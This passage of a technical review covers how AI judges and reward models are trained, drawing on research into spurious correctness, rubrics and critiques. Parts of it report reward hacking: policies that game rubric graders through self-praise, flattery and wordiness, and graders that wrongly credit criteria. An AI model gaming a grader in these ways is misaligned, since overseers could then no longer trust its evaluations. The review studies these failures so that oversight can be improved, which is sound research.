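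On HelpSteer3 pairs, the combined reward raised consistency by 0.121 over the starting model. On creative writing, which was outside the training domain, the gain was only 0.014, too small to mean much with 207 pairs. The main benefit there was that the reasons did not get worse.

DeepSeek-R1 then checked individual reasons for seven kinds of flaw. One was one-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other. Before training, 17.8% of the reasons had this flaw. Verdict-only training raised the share to 62.0%, while the combined reward cut it to 0.05%. The cut is partly due to the design, because the checklists contain only problems, which pure praise rarely matches. The design does not explain the increase under the verdict-only reward. Remarks such as that the code has a logical error or that one response is more detailed also replaced reasons that pointed to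 the exact place of an error.

A verdict-only reward does not score the reasons, which explains why they could drift but not why they got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking barely affects the reward, so training replaces it with easier cues. They also suspect that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them.

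The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning, because the reward no longer depended on the verdict. The paper gives no figures for this version.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which can mislead readers who know the term from AI safety. In that field, it usually refers to a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well during training so that its developers will not change it. A judge that picks the better advertisement because of its emoji has learned a poor way to judge, but it is not pretending to have good values.

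### A rerun with less data

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later compared the combined reward with a verdict-only reward on two other models and found no advantage for the combined reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge averaged 65.9% accuracy over seven benchmarks with either reward. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge averaged 66.6% with the combined reward and 67.4% with the verdict-only one.

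This comparison puts the combined reward at a disadvantage, because it needs human reasons, which only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had, while the verdict-only judges trained on all of them. The result could equally mean that reasons made up for most of the missing data. Still, developers usually have to choose between a small set of pairs with reasons and a larger set without them, because verdicts are much more common than written justifications.

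Li and colleagues worked around the shortage by training a helper model on the human critiques to list the points a good judgment should cover, then using it on pairs that have only a verdict. They ran their method with and without the reward for covering these points, on the same 60,000 pairs. Without the reward, the share of the Gemma judge's right verdicts that came with unreliable reasons rose from 17.1% to 25.8%, and accuracy fell on six of the seven benchmarks. Rewarding reasons therefore helped when the amount of data was held fixed, although the other parts of the method stayed in place in both runs.

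### Spurious correctness

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with a simpler measure. It calls a judgment spuriously correct if the verdict is right but the reasons do not agree with a reference rationale. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge picks the right response but justifies the choice by saying that its bullets make it easy to scan, while the reference rationale credits its empathy.

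The rate of spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts that have this fault. A second measure, the fidelity score, is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

fidelity = accuracy · (1 − rate of spurious correctness)

Before any further training, Qwen3-14B judges 74.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, and 40.0% of these correct verdicts are spurious. Its fidelity is therefore 0.741 · 0.600, or 44.5%.

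A grading model makes the comparison in three steps. It finds the factors in the reference that decided the verdict, checks whether the judge's reasons explicitly name them, and returns a pass or a fail. A judge that blames the tone of a response when the reference points to a calculation error fails, and so does one that gives only vague reasons. For training, Lai and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the verdict is right and the reasons pass, and to 0 otherwise. They compared this with a verdict-only reward on two sizes of Qwen3. The last three columns give the rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, another set of preferences:

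| Judge | Reward | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Before training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B | Verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 8B | Verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| 14B | Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B | Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
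| 14B | Verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

The verdict-only reward made the 14B judge's reasons worse on all three sets, by 7 to 9 points. The 8B judge's reasons got slightly better on one set and slightly worse on the other two. Verdict-only training can therefore damage a judge's reasons, but doesn't always. With only one training run for each version, we can't tell whether the difference between the judges comes from their size or from chance.

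Checking the reasons lowered the spurious rate in every case but did little to make the verdicts more accurate. Compared with the verdict-only reward, it raised accuracy by less than a point on HelpSteer3 and not at all on PPE-Preference. The only large gain was 3.9 points, for the 14B judge on RewardBench 2.

The finished 8B judge also showed no clear advantage in an outside test. Sun and colleagues compared it with a Qwen3-8B judge they had trained on verdicts alone, using far fewer pairs. The R-Align judge judged 48.6% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both response orders, against 48.3% for theirs, and scored slightly lower on RM-Bench (72.8% against 73.5%). The two judges differed in training data and method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Like Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

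### Do better reasons predict better policies?

Lai and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a judge's reasons predict how well it will train a policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of several judges and averaged each policy's scores on eight benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the correlation between a judge's fidelity and its policy's average score was 0.947, compared with 0.366 for the judge's accuracy.

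The analysis covers the six judges in the last table and one more, RRM-32B. RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate on HelpSteer3, about the same as the untrained Qwen3-14B, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts were spurious. The policy it trained deteriorated badly, even though the reward kept rising. Such an extreme case strongly affects the correlations. Because its policy was very poor despite ordinary accuracy, it weakens the correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and because it also had the lowest fidelity, it strengthens the correlation between fidelity and policy quality.

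The paper's tables give these figures for the other six judges:

| Judge | Reward | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Average score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Before training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B | Verdict only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B | Verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B | Before training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B | Verdict only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
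| 14B | Verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Calculating the correlations again without RRM-32B changes the picture considerably:

| Test set | Fidelity, as reported | Accuracy, as reported | Fidelity, six judges | Accuracy, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.947 | 0.366 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.924 | 0.382 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.963 | 0.220 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

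Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three sets, but most of its lead on HelpSteer3 came from a single judge. Six judges are very few for comparing correlations, especially since these are three versions each of two models.

Two comparisons in the table go against the claim. Verdict-only training lowered the 14B judge's fidelity by 4.4 points, but the policy trained with that judge was slightly better. The same training raised the 8B judge's fidelity by 0.9 points, but the policy trained with that judge was slightly worse. These differences are small and may be noise.

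Lai and colleagues conclude that spurious correctness directly causes policies to decline. Comparing RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B cannot establish this, because the two models differ in size and training as well as in their reasons. The judges rewarded for both verdicts and reasons are better evidence, since each differs from its verdict-only counterpart only in the reward, and both produced better policies. But this comparison does not separate the effect of better reasons from that of better verdicts, because the 14-billion-parameter judge's verdicts improved too.

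### Who decides which reasons are right

In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and graded whether each judge's reasons agreed with them. It was also one of the judges, and had the lowest rate of spurious correctness, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, compared with 11.7% for the next best, GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. Gemini's lead may be real, but a model is also likely to agree with reasons it wrote itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives a related warning that using the same family of judges for the training reward and the final evaluation "creates a circular test".

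Lai and colleagues used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade reasons during training. They picked it from four open models because it agreed most closely with Gemini, which also produced the references in the training data. A judge could therefore lower its measured rate partly by learning which kinds of reason Gemini tends to give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is less exposed to this problem because its checklists came from people, and a Qwen model did the matching in training while DeepSeek-R1 did it in the final test.

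Human annotators checked the grading by comparing 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales with Gemini's references. Gemini's grading decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found). Because the annotators relied on the same references, this result supports the grading but doesn't show that the references are correct.

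Gemini wrote the references for HelpSteer3 by merging reviews from several human annotators. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it was told only which response had won and had to explain why. When Gemini judged the PPE-Preference pairs itself, it agreed with the labels only 62.7% of the time, so for more than a third of them it had probably justified a verdict it would not have given.

Even a good reference may give only one of several valid reasons for a verdict. If the reference for the water notices mentions only the word limit, a judge that prefers B because A repeats the hours would fail, although the repetition is a real fault. People also give different reasons for the same verdict. In one HelpSteer3 pair, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister. Three annotators preferred the same response. One liked that it plainly corrected the user's mistake, while another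 objected that the rejected response made a claim without sources.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it mostly theoretical. They argue that if many different reasons were valid, strong models would often disagree with the references, and they rarely do. This is reasonable, but strong models could also agree because they have similar training and notice similar things. The best models recovered only about 40% of the points in the human checklists, which suggests less convergence. That test is stricter, however, because it counts every point annotators raised, not only the decisive one.

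Agreement with a reference, whoever wrote it, also leaves open whether the judge's reasons are faithful.

### Checking reasons without a reference

One way to accept several valid reasons is to check each rationale against the responses. Sun and colleagues give each judgment three scores. Soundness is high if the responses support the judge's claims and each conclusion follows from the claims before it. Coverage is high if the reasons address the issues that matter most in the comparison. Decision support is high if the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall quality zero.

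They apply these scores to judgments that all reach the right verdict, where a verdict-only reward has nothing to teach. In one example, the question is how many hours light needs to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a conversion error and arrives at about five minutes. Two sampled judgments both pick A:

| Reasons for picking A | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
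|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies B's conversion error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Calls B's five minutes correct, prefers A's simpler presentation | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

DPO then trains the judge to prefer the first judgment to the second. When about 3,000 such pairs were added to verdict-only training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge got 52.9% of RM-Bench comparisons right in both orders, up from 46.7%, and 42.6% of JudgeBench comparisons, up from 39.1%.

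The reasons also became more like human ones, although the training used no human reasons. Average precision on the checklists from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the same-verdict pairs, and 0.262 after training with them. Checking reasons for soundness and matching them to human reasons therefore seem to reward some of the same qualities.

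This approach still needs something to decide which issues matter, in this case GPT-4o-mini, which does not see the judgments. On 500 comparisons with human-annotated issues, it found 29% of the issues that people had listed, and 32% of the issues it proposed were on the human list. The larger GPT-4o found only 30% of the human-listed issues. Some of the issues GPT-4o-mini proposed that people had not listed may be valid, but a judge trained this way learns to cover the issues GPT-4o-mini selects.

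## Rubrics as supervision

A judge that must choose for itself which issues matter can do so poorly, as GPT-4o-mini did when it found only 29% of the issues that people had listed. A rubric usually specifies the issues before the judge reads any response.

Training can use a rubric in three ways. First, a developer can give the overseer the rubric as input, alongside the request and the response, so that it learns to reach verdicts by applying the rubric. Second, annotators can label each rubric item separately. They would give Notice A a 0 for the word limit, a 1 for the details and a 1 for being easy to scan, and the overseer would learn to predict all three labels. Third, the overseer can learn to write the rubric, which either the overseer or a second model then applies. Many systems combine these methods.

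Rubrics also vary in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. A holistic rubric has one overall grade, an analytic rubric has a grade for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric has a yes or no for each small item. The criteria can come from the request (the 100-word limit), from faults in earlier outputs (notices that repeat the hours) or from outside knowledge (the notice period a landlord must give by law).

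### From items to a score

To use a rubric as a reward, developers have to turn the items into one number. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a weighted sum, divided by the highest total a response could earn:

S = Σ wₖ · gₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here gₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. The rubric for the water notices gives 5 points for keeping to 100 words, 3 for the day, hours and phone number, and 1 for being easy to scan. Notice A scores 4/9, or 0.44, and notice B scores 8/9, or 0.89.

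If the weight of "easy to scan" rises from 1 to 6, A scores 9/14 (0.64) and B scores 8/14 (0.57). A now beats B, even though the marks on each item haven't changed. The two notices tie on the details, so A wins whenever "easy to scan" has a higher weight than the word limit.

Suppose a third notice, C, has 90 words, neat bullets and all the details, but promises residents a rent refund that the manager never mentioned. With the original weights, C gets a perfect score of 1 because no item covers invented promises. Adding an item for them with a weight of −4 cuts C's score to 5/9, or 0.56, and leaves B's at 0.89.

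*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that gives credit for avoiding each fault and divides by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. B then scores 12/13 and C 9/13. For any one request, the variant only adds a constant and changes the divisor, so the ranking stays the same. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which also removes the numerical difference between the two scoring methods.

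Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm from missing criteria. The error in the direction training pushes the policy is at most proportional to the total weight those criteria should have had. This bound describes the worst case. A missing criterion does no damage as long as every response meets it, but starts to matter once the policy finds responses like C.

### What stated criteria change in training

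An overseer trained on verdicts alone has to infer both the criteria and whether a response meets them. With a rubric in the input, it only has to learn to judge whether the response meets the stated criteria. The criteria can also change from one request to the next. If one rubric requires at most 100 words and another at least 100, a fixed preference for short responses will fail on one of them. But this works only if the training rubrics vary. If they all reward brevity, the overseer can ignore the rubric and learn to prefer short responses.

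An early judge gives some evidence for this. *Prometheus* (2023) describes Llama 2 Chat models fine-tuned on about 1,000 different rubrics, each describing what deserves a score from 1 to 5. The judge read an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer, then wrote feedback and a score. To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed one at a time from the training of the 7-billion-parameter version. The table gives the correlation with GPT-4's scores. Vicuna Bench is an outside set of 80 prompts, for which the team wrote rubrics by hand:

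| Training of the judge | Familiar rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| No training as a judge | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.175 |

Removing the rubric made little difference when the criteria were familiar, presumably because the judge could infer them from the instruction and the reference answer. It lowered performance by about 0.10 on new rubrics and on Vicuna Bench, where the judge had not learned what to look for. Removing the written feedback lowered performance more than removing the rubric did on both familiar and new rubrics, but less on Vicuna Bench. A judge that writes no feedback also does less computation before scoring, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value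 of reasons.

GPT-4 scored the test responses in all three columns, and the first two test sets came from the same procedure as the training data. The figures therefore measure how well the judge imitates GPT-4, which is not quite the same as how well it judges.

The team also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on only 12 broad rubrics, such as "logical thinking". Its correlation on new rubrics was 0.454, compared with 0.450 for the untrained model and 0.860 for the version trained on the varied rubrics. On a set of human preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, training on the 12 broad rubrics lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 67.4%, while training on the varied ones raised it to 79.2%. The two versions also learned from different responses, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

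### Labels for single items

Separate labels make some shortcuts harder to learn. An overseer could predict the verdict "B is better" from a general dislike of bullets, but that dislike would not predict the item labels, because A gets a 1 for being easy to scan and B gets a 0. To predict both the items and the total, the overseer has to treat bullets differently depending on the item.

*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) uses such labels to train an overseer that gives each rubric level a probability and writes no text. A language model turns the conversation, response and criterion into one vector, and the description of each level into another. Each level's score is 100 times the cosine between its vector and the first one. The cosine measures similarity and is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If a criterion has two levels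 with cosines of 0.62 and 0.60, their scores are 62 and 60, and the first level gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%.

The training loss has two parts. The first rewards a high probability for the correct level, and the second penalizes distant mistakes more than near ones. If the correct level is 3 out of 5, the second part is 0.25 when all the probability is on level 4 and 0.5 when it is all on level 5.

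Paramasivam and Rajkumar used 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria, about two thirds of them from the Prometheus training data. On new criteria from the same sources, RubriX chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Jev, a commercial model that also picks from options without writing text, and 49.8% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. But Jev was more accurate than RubriX on six of eight sets of human labels from other sources. RubriX seems to have learned from item labels how to apply a familiar style of rubric more than how to apply rubrics in general.

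Because RubriX encodes the response and the level description separately, it can't use one to interpret the other, which makes it poorly suited to checking a specific fact. The experiment doesn't show whether writing reasons would help, since none of RubriX, Jev, or the Qwen3-8B judge wrote any. RubriX's main advantage is speed. Once it has processed a rubric, each judgment takes about 28 milliseconds, however long the rubric is.

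### Overseers that write their own rubrics

People rarely have time to write a rubric for every request. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) divides the automatic alternatives into methods that prompt an existing model for criteria and methods that train a model to write rubrics. Rubric-ARM is a well-known example of the second kind. Xu, Liu and colleagues built it from two copies of Qwen3-8B in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026). One copy reads only the request and writes a rubric. The other reads the request, the two responses being compared and the rubric, then explains how each criterion applies and gives a verdict.

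After fine-tuning on synthetic examples, the two copies, a rubric writer and a judge, take turns training with reinforcement learning. While the writer stays fixed, the judge gets one reward for the right verdict and another for a layout that addresses every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict and 0 otherwise.

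Neither reward depends on whether the criteria are good. Suppose plain paragraphs often won in the training data. For the water notices, the writer could propose "uses paragraphs rather than bullets" and earn as much as it would for the word limit, because either item leads the judge to B. Training on verdicts can therefore put a shortcut into the rubric. But a person reading the rubric could notice the shortcut, which is much harder when it is in the weights of a reward model. The writer also never sees the responses, so it can't choose a winner first and tailor the criteria to it.

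The table gives accuracy averaged over ten test sets, and separately on two of them:

| Judge | Average | Precise instruction following | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write and apply rubrics | 58.9% | 21.9% | 61.8% |
| Writer and judge fine-tuned separately | 70.1% | 34.4% | 67.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8% | 41.9% | 69.8% |
| Rubric-ARM without the layout reward | 72.6% | 25.6% | 70.8% |
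| Rubric-ARM with the writer trained first | 72.4% | 24.4% | 71.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the layout reward and the order of training both matter, but more than 70% of each difference comes from the test of precise instruction following. Without that test, the last three rows average 78.4%, 77.8% and 77.6%. None of these versions removes the rubric, so reinforcement learning on verdicts could explain the gain over separate fine-tuning even without a rubric.

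A comparison of untrained judges in the same paper does isolate the effect of adding rubrics, although it also adds a second model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when it judged directly and 71.3% with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 mini. Its accuracy on precise instruction following rose from 13.2% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Rubrics seem to help most when a request has explicit requirements that a judge might overlook. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. A judge without a rubric preferred a response about armed conflict, while Rubric-ARM wrote a rule that the response must address thumb wars and chose the correct response.

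Other systems train the rubric writer alongside the policy. *EvoLM* (2026) does this while keeping the judge fixed. *EvoRubrics* (2026) does it on the grounds that a fixed rubric stops separating good responses from bad ones as the policy improves.

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. *C2* (2026) describes a judge trained to guard against this by first labeling the rubric as helpful or misleading. Training rewards the judge for a correct label as well as a correct verdict. If the judge labels the rubric misleading, the system has it decide without the rubric.

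### Who should supply the criteria

Rezaei and colleagues compared rubrics from different sources by training policies on them. People wrote rubrics for about 1,500 general requests and 1,900 expert ones, mostly in science and maths. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a synthetic set for the same requests. In a third version, called OnlineRubrics, o3-mini kept adding to the human rubrics during training. At every step it compared eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turned any differences that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria, about eight per request.

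All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, the AlpacaEval columns give the win rates of policies trained on the general requests. The last two columns are for policies trained on the expert requests, with GPQA a test of graduate-level science:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Expert requests, win rate | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
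| One overall score, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Synthetic rubrics | 39.5% | 28.2% | 46.4% | 36.6% |
| Human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 51.8% | 36.2% |
| Human rubrics plus additions, compared with the initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 61.0% | 37.6% |
| Human rubrics plus additions, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Human rubrics beat synthetic ones on most measures, and the additions helped further. Human rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but this gain disappeared after adjusting for length, so the policy seems to have won mainly by writing more. The additions still produced a gain of 2 to 3 points after the adjustment. Some of them penalised padding, such as "over-enumeration".

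These results are about policies. Rezaei and colleagues applied the rubrics with an existing model, GPT-4.1 mini, and did not train an overseer, so the table doesn't show which criteria would teach an overseer best. They also tested several existing models as graders by comparing their scores with human marks for individual criteria. The graders' area under the ROC curve averaged 0.811 on general requests and 0.768 on expert ones. This is the probability that a grader scores a met criterion higher than an unmet one, so guessing would give 0.5.

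### Judges that misapply the rubric

A stated criterion helps only if the grader applies it as written. Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B applying the rubrics. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the grader, by weight, three frontier models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so the policy was increasingly learning to satisfy the grader rather than the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

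Graders wrongly credited more than 53,000 criteria, and these errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, graders gave full credit when a response met only part of a requirement, which is like crediting a notice for its details when it gives the day and hours but no phone number. In the second, they credited a claim that the response only implied. In the third, they accepted text on the right topic in place of the specific point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

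Strong models sometimes also replace the rubric with a standard of their own. In one example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required Chinese output, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user had written in English. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's decision on one rubric item can change with the other items it scores at the same time, even when the response stays the same.

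A program could count the words in the water notices without any of these problems. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that may run up to three short programs while checking a response. The programs help with limits, dates and layout, but not with a rubric item such as "is clear".

### Vague items and missing ones

An overseer can learn the same shortcuts from labels for a single rubric item, such as "is clear", as from overall verdicts. If annotators call bulleted responses clear 90% of the time, an overseer that looks only for bullets can reduce its loss on this item as much as the length rule did on the 1,000 pairs. The rubric limits the effect on the score if the shortcut works on only one item. If "is clear" is worth 1 point out of 9, the shortcut can change the score by at most a ninth. But if the rubric consists of "is clear", "is well organised"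 and "is helpful", a preference for bullets could decide all three.

Indirect evidence suggests that vague items cause problems. *RubricEval* (2026) tested judges on individual items and found that most did poorly on general quality requirements and on whether a response had completed its task, neither of which has a clear-cut standard. Labels can also be unreliable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes answers that were labeled at the top level even though that level's description ruled out false claims and the answers contained one, such as that an SD card needs no power supply. An overseer trained on such labels would learn to grade more leniently than the rubric's wording allows.

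Even a perfectly applied rubric can leave out important qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare responses from the medical policy trained with the stronger grader to those from the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

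The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to 42.5%, but got slightly worse on the second. It is easier to list what a medical answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. This evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric are also language models with their own biases. But the HealthBench rubrics, which physicians wrote, have a similar skew, with 76% of their weight on content that should be present.

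Rubrics may be unsuitable for some tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal tasks in which rubric scores correlated at 0.150 with the true quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons of pairs.

### Are rubrics harder to game?

Policies can learn to game rubrics, although Chen and colleagues write that rubrics "make evaluation harder to game" than a single score does. Their claim is plausible because a response has to pass many separate checks, but one trick sometimes satisfies them all. Rezaei and colleagues note that policies learn to praise themselves, for example by announcing that the following advice is the most relevant, which can lead a grader to judge the advice relevant. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds flattery and wordiness to the known exploits.

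The survey's theoretical argument also doesn't settle whether rubrics are harder to game. It relies on a theorem that any fixed, finite set of criteria fails to capture some true standard of quality. Chen and colleagues use this theorem against single scores in their chapter on training and against rubrics in their chapter on reliability. It applies more naturally to rubrics, since it is about lists of criteria. The survey also reports that rubrics improve judges' accuracy on ordinary samples but reduce it on adversarial ones, which suggests that rubrics make judges easier to game.

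A proper test would train policies equally hard on a rubric and on a single score from the same judge, then evaluate both with an independent measure. Mahmoud and colleagues trained no policy on a single score, so they show that policies can game rubrics but not whether rubrics are easier or harder to game than a single score. Rezaei and colleagues did train one, but they used o3-mini to give the single score and GPT-4.1 mini to apply the rubrics. Human rubrics did better than the single score on every measure, though by only 1.1 points on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length. Synthetic rubrics, which are what most developers can afford, had no consistent advantage.

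The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that gaming is easier to diagnose with a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify which criteria the grader had wrongly credited, sort the errors by type and find the imbalance in the weights, which they could not have done with a single score. Developers can then add penalties for the faults they find, as OnlineRubrics does during training, or make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a policy cannot rely on a fixed template. This makes the listed criteria harder to exploit but does not help with faults the rubric never listed, such as C's invented refund.

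## Free-form critiques as supervision

A rubric usually fixes what an overseer will check before anyone has seen the output, which is why the original rubric for the water notices missed notice C's invented refund. A critic reads the output before deciding what to criticize, so one that reads notice C can point out that the manager never mentioned a refund.

A critique contains claims about the output that a reader can check one by one, while a rationale supports a verdict. The earlier critique of notice A contains three such claims: the notice runs to 120 words, its last two bullets repeat the hours, and it would fit the limit without them. Anyone can count the words, compare the bullets, and delete them to see whether the notice fits. Deleting them also tests whether the critique is useful, because it shows whether following the advice improves the notice.

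A critic can miss real faults or invent false ones. Recall is the share of real faults the critic finds, and precision is the share of its claims that are true. Training that improves one often worsens the other, and the balance depends on what grades the critique.

### No grade: critiques as extra input

The simplest approach leaves the critic untrained. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had an existing language model write a short critique of each response in a pair without seeing the other response or the human preference. They attached each critique to its response and trained a reward model on 5,000 preferences, using the Bradley–Terry loss with the margin r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻). Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses, and c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques. At test time, the same critic critiqued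 the new responses.

The team tried six critics and three starting models. The table shows accuracy without critiques, with critiques from the small Llama 2 7B Chat, and with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. The first four test columns are parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. PandaLM is a separate set of human preferences. Guessing would score 50%.

| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | PandaLM |
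|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 20.1% | 64.3% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.7% | 49.3% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5% | 70.0% | 62.7% | 75.0% | 42.1% |
| Command 35B base | None | 24.9% | 69.3% | 60.0% | 71.8% | 36.8% |
| Command 35B base | Llama 2 7B Chat | 26.8% | 69.5% | 59.1% | 73.9% | 43.8% |
| Command 35B base | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 85.3% | 50.7% |
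| Command R 35B | None | 38.6% | 73.9% | 75.1% | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Command R 35B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 33.5% | 71.7% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| Command R 35B | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0% | 82.5% | 74.1% | 87.1% | 51.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques made both base models more accurate on every test, but weak critiques could lower accuracy. With critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat, the smallest reward model did worse than random guessing on Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Command R had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, and critiques from each of the six critics lowered its accuracy on every test except Chat Hard.

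Without critiques, the two base models picked the worse response in at least three quarters of the easy comparisons in Chat, yet they beat guessing on Chat Hard, where the worse response often looks more appealing. A model that had learned to prefer the plainer response would produce this pattern. Accuracy on Chat rose to 91% with more training pairs, so 5,000 pairs may have been too few to correct such a shortcut. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques didn't correct it either, since accuracy on Chat stayed below 40%.

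Ye and colleagues also found that 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques were more useful than 200,000 without critiques, and concluded that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. But GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued the test responses, so part of the gain comes from a stronger model's help during the test. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker critic, the advantage almost disappeared at 200,000 pairs.

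This training teaches the reward model to score a response using its critique. If the critic is usually right, the reward model can learn to base the score on the critique's tone rather than the response itself. It then repeats the critic's mistakes, so if the critic favors neat bullets, notice A will get a higher score.

A reward model can also write the critique itself. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) introduced this design, called CLoud. The model first learns to imitate critiques from a larger model. It then writes its own critiques of the training responses, and a scoring layer learns from those. On RewardBench, CLoud was more accurate than an ordinary reward model by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion.

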